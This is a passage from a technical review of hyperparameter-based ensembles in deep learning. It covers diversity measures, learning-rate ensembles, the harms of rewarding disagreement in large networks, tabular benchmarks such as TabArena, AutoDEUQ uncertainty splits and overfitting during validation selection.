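The most successful variant combined a high learning rate with a low weight decay. A learning rate of 1.0 alone gave 73.5% accuracy, and a weight decay of 0.00001 alone gave 74.1%, but together they gave 75.7%. In all the joint variants, the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.00001, which fits D'Angelo and colleagues' finding that test error depends on this product. Changing both settings while keeping their product fixed may make networks err differently without making them much less accurate.

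Deng and colleagues also changed one hyperparameter at a time. They tuned a graph neural network, then varied its dropout rate, width or number of training epochs, and compared each variant with the tuned network over five random seeds. Error inconsistency was usually lowest near the tuned value and rose in either direction away from it. On Amazon-Ratings, a graph of products, moving the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 nearly doubled the error inconsistency.

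Complementary gain is a measure that separates useful differences from weakness. It is the share of examples that at least one network gets right, minus the accuracy of the better network. For two networks, this is the share that only the weaker one gets right. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, stopping training early produced high error inconsistency but little complementary gain, probably because the network had not learned enough.

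Their clearest example is a difference in architecture. On Snap-Patents, a network of patent citations, some models used the direction of the citations and others ignored it. Two retrained copies of the same model had an error inconsistency of 12.0% and a complementary gain of 6.0%. Pairing the two kinds of model raised error inconsistency to 34.1% but complementary gain to only 7.9%, because most of the disagreement came from one kind being better.

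### Ensembles from learning-rate tuning

Jin and Wu (2024), in *Boosting Deep Ensembles with Learning Rate Tuning*, built ensembles from networks that tuning normally discards. They trained each architecture with 16 learning-rate schedules, four settings for each of four types: a rate that falls in steps, a single rise and fall, a warm-up followed by a smooth decline, and a mixture of several cycles. They set every random seed to 0 so that only the schedules would differ.

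They held out 10% of the training images to choose the ensemble members. They preferred focal selection, a rule for finding networks that make different mistakes. The table gives the test accuracy.

| | Best single network | Selected ensemble | All 16 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-10 | 97.34% | 97.49% (2 members) | 97.25% |
| Wide ResNet 28-10, CIFAR-100 | 83.58% | 85.32% (11 members) | 85.23% |
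| ResNeXt-50, Tiny ImageNet | 72.41% | 74.32% (7 members) | 73.61% |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 91.16% | 91.37% (3 members) | 91.23% |

The table shows the ensemble sizes that scored best among all those tried, which may overstate how well the selected ensembles perform. Careful selection mattered more in some tasks than in others. With four members on CIFAR-100, randomly chosen networks averaged 84.76% accuracy, compared with 84.96% for focal selection. The gap was larger with ResNeXt-50, whose accuracy ranged from 51% to 72% depending on the schedule: random choice gave 72.2% and focal selection 74.3%.

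Jin and Wu report that their four-member ensemble on CIFAR-100 beat a deep ensemble by 2.4 percentage points and a hyper-deep ensemble by 2.2. However, their scores for the other two methods, 82.6% and 82.8%, match those Wenzel and colleagues published in 2020. Jin and Wu trained their own networks with a newer optimiser and stronger data augmentation. Their best single network, at 83.58%, was already more accurate than either older ensemble, so much of the lead must come from better training.

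The study's four-member ensemble gained 1.4 points over the best single network, while the deep ensemble of Wenzel and colleagues had gained 2.5 points over its weaker single network. The study did not include an ensemble that repeats the best schedule with four different seeds, so we cannot tell whether varying the schedule was better than varying the initialisation.

As evidence of diversity, Jin and Wu compared the networks' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. At the end of training, even the most similar pair had a similarity of 0.49, and the average pair was about as dissimilar as two networks trained on different datasets.

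But different weights do not have to produce different predictions. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

2 · max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, −x),

which equals 2x. Its input weights are 1 and −1, and its output weights are 2 and −2. Swapping the two hidden units turns these into −1, 1, −2 and 2. The cosine similarity is now −1, the lowest possible value, yet the output is still 2x for every input. Large networks have a huge number of such rearrangements. Fort and colleagues had also found networks that were far apart in their weights but close in their predictions.

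The gains in accuracy show that the networks' predictions differed to some extent. Comparing their error inconsistency with that of networks trained from different seeds would show whether the schedules made them differ more.

### When more diversity makes an ensemble worse

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles to test whether pushing members apart improves them. They trained the members together and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. One of their four versions uses diversity's contribution to NLL:

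training loss = members' mean NLL + γ · diversity's contribution

Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a negative γ rewards diversity and a positive γ penalises it. The other versions used the variance of the probability given to the true class, the entropy difference described earlier, and the distance of each member's prediction from the average of the others.

They compared each ensemble's accuracy with that of ordinary deep ensembles and counted only differences larger than two standard errors. The small networks were an 8-layer residual network and LeNet. The large ones included an 18-layer residual network and Wide ResNet 28-10.

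| | Helped | No clear change | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity rewarded | 66 | 7 | 12 |
| Large networks, diversity rewarded | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Small networks, diversity penalised | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Large networks, diversity penalised | 37 | 78 | 40 |

The proportions depend on how many extreme values of γ the researchers tried, but the reversal between small and large networks is clear. A smaller test on ImageNet gave consistent results. Three 18-layer networks had an accuracy of 71.5% with ordinary training, 71.1% with γ = −0.5 and 70.2% with γ = −0.9. NLL, the Brier score and ECE followed the same pattern as accuracy in a more detailed analysis of the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

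Abe and colleagues attribute the reversal to confidence. A large network is confident and right about most images, where disagreement can only do harm. If four members each give the true class a probability of 0.99 and one drops to 0.79, the other three cannot make up the difference, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

| | Members' mean NLL | Diversity's contribution | Ensemble's NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
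| All four at 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Three at 0.99, one at 0.79 | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.062 |

On uncertain images, one member's probability for the true class can rise while another's falls. If two members both give the true class 0.5, one can rise to 0.9 and the other fall to 0.1 without changing the ensemble's NLL, because their average is still 0.5. Small networks are uncertain more often, so disagreement hurts their ensembles less.

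Two further experiments support this account. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which the members' predictions had diverged most. When they trained large networks with squared error, which has no such ceiling, rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles.

Part of the damage may come from training the members together rather than from diversity itself. With γ = −1, the loss above becomes the ensemble's own NLL. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles trained directly on this kind of loss with ensembles whose members were trained separately. Separate training was better for all eight ImageNet architectures tested. For example, five 18-layer networks reached 68.1% accuracy when trained separately and 62.7% when trained together.

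Jointly trained ensemble members can shift their outputs in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. For example, two members that both predict 3 could shift to 13 and −7. The average is still 3 and the measured diversity is large, but that diversity contains no information. On new data the shifts cancel less well, and the ensemble's predictions get worse.

This cannot fully explain the results of Abe and colleagues, because the same joint training helped their small networks. But it is a reason to be cautious about applying those results to hyperparameter ensembles, whose members are usually trained separately.

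### The cost of free diversity

Members with different architectures can disagree more without being worse individually. Abe and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with separately trained networks, comparing ensembles that mixed architectures with ensembles that repeated one. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles from 31 CIFAR-10 architectures and 427 from 92 ImageNet architectures, each with four members of similar quality.

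Among ensembles whose members were equally good on average, those that mixed architectures generally had a lower loss. But stronger networks made more similar predictions whatever their architecture, and the best ensembles usually consisted of the strongest networks, with little diversity. The same was true on shifted images, including corrupted ImageNet. Mixing architectures does no harm, but choosing members for their diversity has what Abe and colleagues call an opportunity cost, because it means passing over stronger networks that would have helped more.

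*PSEO* (2025) found a related trade-off when selecting 30 models from a larger pool. As the selection rule gave more weight to diversity, each further increase added less diversity and reduced the individual models' performance more.

Language models complicate the conclusion about size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much lower an ensemble's loss is than the average loss of its members. This reduction corresponds to diversity's contribution, except that the ensemble averages log-probabilities rather than probabilities. In one model family, with ensemble members that differed only in random seed, the reduction scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.162, so models ten times larger gain about 31% less from averaging.

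The part of the avoidable loss that remained after averaging fell faster, with an exponent of −0.240, or about 42% for each tenfold increase. As models grow, averaging therefore removes less loss in absolute terms but a larger share of the avoidable loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed total number of parameters, an ensemble becomes more competitive with a single larger model as the total grows. The exact shares depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, and the models in this family all had the same hyperparameters. The results still suggest that diversity is useful in large models, even though they have less of it.

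### Does the argument reach hyperparameter ensembles?

Abe and colleagues list hyperparameter ensembles among the methods that had achieved at most modest gains over deep ensembles, but none of their experiments varied only L2 regularisation, dropout or label smoothing. The six steps of their argument apply to different degrees when ensemble members are trained separately and selected greedily by validation NLL.

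1. An ensemble's NLL is its members' mean NLL minus diversity's contribution. This is an identity, so it holds for hyperparameter ensembles too.
2. Making members more diverse makes them individually worse. This is often true of hyperparameters, because most settings are worse than the best one. It is not always true, since the ImageNet network with label smoothing of 0.2 was as accurate as a plain retrained copy and its errors differed more from those of the base model.
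3. Large networks are confident and right about most examples, where disagreement only does harm. This applies to disagreement from any source. The harm should be smaller on difficult tasks, where fewer predictions are confident and right.
4. Training cannot restrict disagreement to the examples that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. Changing a hyperparameter cannot do so either, as it affects the whole network.
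5. The members therefore lose more than diversity gains. This step does not carry over, because greedy selection leaves out a network whose disagreements do more harm than good on the validation data.
6. Even diversity that costs nothing is worth less than stronger members. This applies in full to anyone who could spend the computation of a hyperparameter search on training larger networks instead.

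The protection in step 5 is limited, since a lead on the validation data can disappear on test data or after a shift.

The results of Wenzel and colleagues fit this reading fairly well. Their hyper-deep ensembles improved NLL much more for LeNet on CIFAR-100 than for Wide ResNet 28-10, as expected from the argument about size. But NLL also improved for the wide network on CIFAR-10, even though that network is confident and right about nearly every image and the ensemble members disagreed more. Evidently, members that are trained separately and then selected can avoid the damage that Abe and colleagues found in jointly trained ones.

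### What is known about each setting

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank L2 regularisation, dropout, label smoothing and the learning rate by how much each improves an ensemble's NLL or calibration. The ImageNet results suggest a tentative order for accuracy. Varying the learning rate and weight decay together did best, followed by moderate label smoothing. Varying dropout or weight decay alone did no better than using new starting weights. The differences are small enough that repeated runs could reverse this order.

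For L2 regularisation, the evidence is better for changing the value that all members share than for giving each member its own. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tuned ensembles of language models for the limit of very many members. In all but one of the settings tried, the best ensembles used the same learning rate as the best single model, half its weight decay and twice as many passes through the data. This agrees with the linear theory of Sollich and Krogh.

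*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) found that retuning the learning rate and weight decay added little for ensembles of only two members. The two results are compatible, because in the linear theory the best penalty falls as the number of members grows. Fredsgaard and Schmidt likewise found only small gains from retuning weight decay for ensembles of four or eight.

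The evidence on dropout is mixed. On ImageNet, pairing the base model with a network trained at any of the seven dropout rates in the accuracy range worked no better than pairing it with a plain retrained copy. In graph networks, Deng and colleagues list dropout among the settings that strongly diversify ensemble members. Their comparison includes weak networks, which inflate error inconsistency, but complementary gain often rose as well. The difference may also reflect the task, because graph networks often have little training data and depend more on regularisation. Where dropout acts much like an L2 penalty, as in some linear models, varying both would add little.

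Label smoothing changed the errors on ImageNet more than new starting weights did, even at strengths that did not reduce accuracy. The least smoothed member dominates the average, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues first scaled each network's outputs by a temperature to make the networks' influence more equal. The retrained copy of the base model was over-confident and needed a temperature of 1.1, while networks with smoothing of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 were under-confident and needed 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

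Abe and colleagues found that label smoothing of 0.1 reduced the harm from rewarding diversity in large networks, as their account of confidence predicts, but did not eliminate it. Their accuracy figures don't measure its effect on calibration or on the ranking of predictions by confidence.

Of the four, the learning rate has the most direct evidence, because Jin and Wu built ensembles by varying it alone. Their gains over single networks were largest for networks trained from scratch. The gain was 0.2 percentage points for the fine-tuned vision transformer and between 0.04 and 0.44 points on three tests for a fine-tuned language model, LLaMA-7B. Fine-tuned members start from the same pretrained weights and train only briefly, so a different schedule is less able to lead them to different solutions.

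## Ensembles built from hyperparameter searches on tabular and scientific data

Jin and Wu built their ensembles from networks that a learning-rate search had already trained. Automated tools for tabular data, such as customer records or blood tests, have built ensembles this way for about a decade. A search over 200 settings leaves 200 trained models, and choosing among them requires only their stored predictions on validation data. Prediction then takes more computation, because every new row has to pass through all the selected models instead of one.

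### From auto-sklearn to tuning for the ensemble

An early example is auto-sklearn, described in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer et al., 2015). It searched over 15 types of classifier and 110 hyperparameters, then used greedy selection to combine models it had tried. It won the first phase of a public contest for automated machine learning and outperformed earlier systems on over 100 datasets. Part of that success came from starting the search with settings that had worked on similar datasets, so these results do not isolate the ensemble's benefit.

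The search in auto-sklearn looks for models that are good individually. Lacoste, Larochelle and colleagues (2014), in *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization*, had already proposed building the ensemble during the search. Lévesque, Gagné and Sabourin (2016), in *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization for Ensemble Learning*, went further and tuned each new model for what it would add to the others. Each round of their method has four steps:

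1. Remove one member from the ensemble. The members take turns.
2. For every model trained so far, calculate the validation loss of the remaining members with that model added. This needs no new training.
3. Fit a curve that predicts this loss from the hyperparameters, use it to pick a promising new setting, and train a model with that setting.
4. Fill the vacant place with whichever trained model now gives the lowest loss.

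The loss is the squared fraction of members that misclassify an example, averaged over the validation data. Suppose three members remain and two of them get an example wrong. If a fourth member is also wrong, the loss on that example is (3/4)² = 0.56, and if it is right, the loss is (2/4)² = 0.25. On an example that all three get right, the loss is (1/4)² = 0.06 if the fourth is wrong and 0 if it is right. A correct answer from the fourth member therefore reduces the loss five times as much when two of the others are wrong as when none are.

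Lévesque and colleagues tested this on 18 tabular datasets with support vector machine classifiers, trying 200 settings per search. Among four methods, theirs had an average rank of 1.89, compared with 2.81 for greedy selection after an ordinary search. On CIFAR-10, they tuned the learning rates, weight decays and some normalisation settings of a small convolutional network. The ensembles from their method had a slightly but significantly lower error rate (p = 0.005). All these ensembles used majority voting, and the researchers measured only classification errors, so it is unclear whether the predicted probabilities improved.

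### TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a large, current public benchmark that tests ensembles built from hyperparameter searches. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met other criteria. They compared 16 types of model. For most types, they tried one default setting and 200 random ones, then used greedy selection to combine models of that type into a weighted average.

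The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. A method with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss, and a default random forest has 1,000 points. The table shows two neural networks (RealMLP and TabM) and two methods that add up the predictions of many small decision trees (LightGBM and CatBoost).

| | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows, tuned → ensembled |
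|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 | 0.49 → 10.26 |
| TabM | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 | 0.17 → 1.47 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 | 0.33 → 2.64 |
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 | 0.08 → 0.65 |

RealMLP gained 220 points from ensembling, which means that the ensemble should beat the tuned version in about 78% of comparisons. CatBoost gained only 14 points, so its ensemble should win about 52% of the time. Without ensembling, CatBoost would have led the benchmark. The ensembles took as long to train as the tuned models but were eight to 21 times slower at prediction.

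Erickson and colleagues split the training data into eight parts, trained eight models with each setting, holding out a different part each time, and averaged the eight. Each tuned model was therefore already an ensemble with one shared setting, which makes the gain from combining settings more relevant here than a gain over a single network. But the final ensembles also contained more models, which may account for some of the gain. The benchmark has no ensemble of equal size that uses only the best setting, so it cannot separate the effect of varying the settings from the effect of adding models.

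RealMLP's search comes close to the hyperparameter ensembles that Wenzel and colleagues studied. Its random configurations used dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, a range of weight decays, and label smoothing, which was off in about half of the configurations and between 0.005 and 0.1 in the rest. The search also varied the learning rate, width and depth, so the 220-point gain can't be attributed to any one setting. TabM gained less, perhaps because each TabM network already averages 32 members that share most of their weights.

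An ensemble drawn from all the model types worked better still, outperforming every individual type in a simulation. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had likewise found on ImageNet that changing a network's architecture altered its errors more than changing its hyperparameters.

### What the benchmark measures

Most of TabArena's scores measure little about uncertainty. *Position* (2026) counts 30 datasets with two classes, eight with more than two, and 13 with numerical targets. For two classes, the score is ROC AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher predicted probability than a random negative one, which depends only on the order of the predictions. If a model's probabilities all moved closer to 0.5 without changing order, its calibration could change substantially while its ROC AUC stayed the same. For numerical targets, the score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE)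 of a single predicted value, which ignores any stated uncertainty.

Only the eight multi-class datasets use NLL, so the overall Elo ratings mainly reflect ranking and error. Even the NLL results could partly reflect overall confidence, which a single temperature can correct. *Beyond IID* (2026) offers some evidence for this from the follow-up benchmark, BeyondArena. The benchmark does not normally recalibrate probabilities, but in a test on the multi-class tasks, recalibration made only two of 11 model types worse, one of which was RealMLP.

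BeyondArena has 142 datasets and uses 25 random settings per model because of the cost. Some of its tasks involve a natural distribution shift, such as predicting for later dates or for a hospital absent from the training data. It also includes tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables, often artificial ones. They take a new training table as input and make predictions without changing their weights. In June 2026, the foundation models did best on small tables, while conventional models with tuning and ensembling still won on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on tasks with unseen groups, such as a new hospital. BeyondArena used the same metrics as TabArena, so these wins do not show better calibration under shift.

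Foundation models have since overtaken tuned ensembles on two tabular benchmarks. *TabAbax* (2026) reports the BeyondArena ranking for October 2026, in which at least ten foundation models with default settings ranked above RealMLP, the best of the tuned and ensembled models. The top foundation model led RealMLP by more than 250 points. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a foundation model was also in first place on TabArena by September. A hyperparameter ensemble is therefore no longer the most accurate option for a typical table, although it may still be for particular kinds of table.

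### Variance within and between members

For numerical targets, an ensemble can report two kinds of uncertainty. Egele, Lusch and colleagues (2021), in *AutoDEUQ*, trained networks that predict both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. The training loss is the NLL of a normal distribution, which apart from a constant is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises errors that are large for the stated variance. For M members with average mean μ̄, the total predictive variance is

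(1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first part, the members' average variance, estimates the noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). The second, the variance between their means, estimates uncertainty about the underlying function (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose three members predict the strength of a concrete sample as 38, 40 and 42 megapascals, with variances of 9, 16 and 11. The average variance is 12 and the variance between the means is 4, so the total variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4 megapascals. More measurements of similar samples should reduce the variance between the means, but not the average variance.

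In practice, the two parts are harder to separate. A heavily regularised network fits the data less closely and learns a larger variance to account for its errors, which raises the first part even if the data are no noisier. If all members extrapolate the same way, the second part is close to zero even for inputs far from the training data.

### AutoDEUQ

Egele and colleagues searched over architecture and training settings together. An evolutionary method changed the layers and their connections, while Bayesian optimisation chose the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and stopping rules. None of these is L2 regularisation, dropout or label smoothing, so the results are about varying training in general. The search produced 500 networks per dataset, and greedy selection picked five of them by negative log-likelihood (NLL).

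The first test used noisy samples of a sine curve with a wide gap in the middle. Varying both architecture and training settings gave the most plausible spread between members away from the data. Varying only one of them gave a less plausible spread in the gap, and 500 random initialisations of one hand-tuned network mostly produced similar curves. These judgements were based on plots of one simple dataset, without a score.

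The main test used ten standard regression datasets, five of which appear here. Egele and colleagues created the "settings only" ensemble by adapting Wenzel and colleagues' method to regression.

| | NLL, deep ensemble | NLL, settings only | NLL, AutoDEUQ | RMSE, deep ensemble | RMSE, AutoDEUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 3.06 | 4.09 | 2.86 | 6.03 | 4.38 |
| Energy use | 1.38 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 2.09 | 0.39 |
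| Protein structure | 2.83 | 21.12 | 2.48 | 4.71 | 3.52 |
| Boston house prices | 2.41 | 2.15 | 2.46 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| Wine quality | 0.94 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

AutoDEUQ had a lower NLL than the deep ensemble on eight of the ten datasets. On the other two, Boston house prices and wine quality, its NLL was slightly higher, but the differences were within one standard error. Its errors were smaller on both, so its predicted variances must have been less accurate.

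The comparison gives AutoDEUQ an advantage, because Egele and colleagues copied the deep ensemble's scores from the original 2016 paper, where its members had not gone through a search over 500 networks. AutoDEUQ's much lower RMSE on concrete and energy suggests that it did better there largely by finding networks that fit better. A fairer baseline would be five copies of the best network from the search, trained from different starting weights.

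The poor scores of the settings-only ensemble are also weak evidence. On the protein data, its RMSE was 5.09, not far from the deep ensemble's 4.71, but its NLL was 21.12. With errors of this size, a normal distribution with a constant standard deviation would get that NLL if the standard deviation were about 0.8, roughly a sixth of the RMSE, so the ensemble was extremely over-confident. Egele and colleagues blame its simple architecture, but this does not explain why the variances were far too small. *Quantifying uncertainty for deep learning based forecasting and flow-reconstruction* (2023) later applied AutoDEUQ and the same variance split to larger scientific problems.

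### When the search finds the same function again

On some scientific data, combining models trained with different settings barely improves predictions. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?*, Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues (2026) generated tables from 316 physical equations and tried 25 random settings for each conventional model. Greedy selection measurably improved only RealMLP. For TabM, CatBoost and two simpler methods, the typical change was indistinguishable from zero, and the procedure usually selected only the best setting. Increasing the rounds of selection from 25 to 200 didn't change the results to four decimal places.

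Tenachi and colleagues suggest that without noise, differently tuned versions of a model converge on the same function and so make the same errors. They think RealMLP was the exception because its search varies the architecture and training schedule more widely. They did not test either explanation separately.

### Overfitting the validation data

A search also tends to overestimate the accuracy of the model that scores best on the validation set. Suppose 200 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 1,000 validation examples, each measured accuracy is typically off by 1.3 percentage points, and the best of the 200 will look about 3.5 points better than it is. The overestimate is about 2.5 points with 25 models, and about 1.1 points with 200 models and 10,000 examples. Real models share many errors, so the overestimate is smaller but still present. Choosing several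 models reduces the effect of any one lucky score, although greedy selection compares all the candidates again at every step, which creates more chances to select a model by luck.

*Q(D)O-ES* (2023) found this gap in ensembles built from auto-sklearn's models. On average the ensembles were significantly better than the best single model. Each method fell back on the single model if no ensemble beat it on validation data, so any loss to that model on test data came from overfitting. The suspected cause is auto-sklearn's practice of scoring models on a single held-out third of the training data. Of two versions of a new selection method, the one that explicitly selected for diversity always ranked better on validation data, though not significantly, and usually ranked worse on test data.

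Greedy selection is less vulnerable to overfitting than some alternatives. *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023) replaced it with a numerical optimiser that can give each model any weight. The optimiser worked well for balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, but for ROC AUC it overfitted and did worse than greedy selection. Greedy weights are coarse, since a model picked twice in ten rounds has a weight of exactly 0.2, and this probably limits how closely they can fit noise in the validation data.

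Better validation helps more than a cleverer rule. Erickson and colleagues found that scoring models on one held-out set instead of eight rotating ones made every type of model look much worse than it could be. BeyondArena repeats a five-part split five times for tables with fewer than 500 training rows, which gave consistently better test performance than a single eight-part split. The smallest tables used by Tenachi and colleagues had 50 rows, with only ten available for choosing among 25 settings. Tuning helped less on these tables than on those with 2,000 rows, although having fewer training rows may also have contributed.

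A large validation set does not make up for unrepresentative data. Egele and colleagues note that greedy selection works well when the validation data represent the cases the model will meet. On BeyondArena's shifted tasks, choosing models on validation data split by date or group gave better test results on average than choosing them on a random split.

### From small tables to large networks

TabArena's experiments trained about 25 million models, with a limit of one hour for each hyperparameter setting on each training set. Developers of a large image or language model cannot train hundreds of full-size versions. They tune smaller models or make a few full-size runs, so they have few leftover models to combine without extra training. Running 20 models at prediction time also takes little compute for tabular data, but often too much for a large language model.

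The gains may also shrink. Many of the tables have only a few thousand rows, so a fitted model depends heavily on chance, and averaging removes much of that variation. In large image classifiers, by contrast, Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement was mostly harmful, and Jin and Wu's fine-tuned networks gained little from varied learning rates.

Overfitting in the selection step should be less of a problem for large models. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so if 200 classifiers all had a true accuracy of 80%, the best validation accuracy among them would be only about 80.5%.
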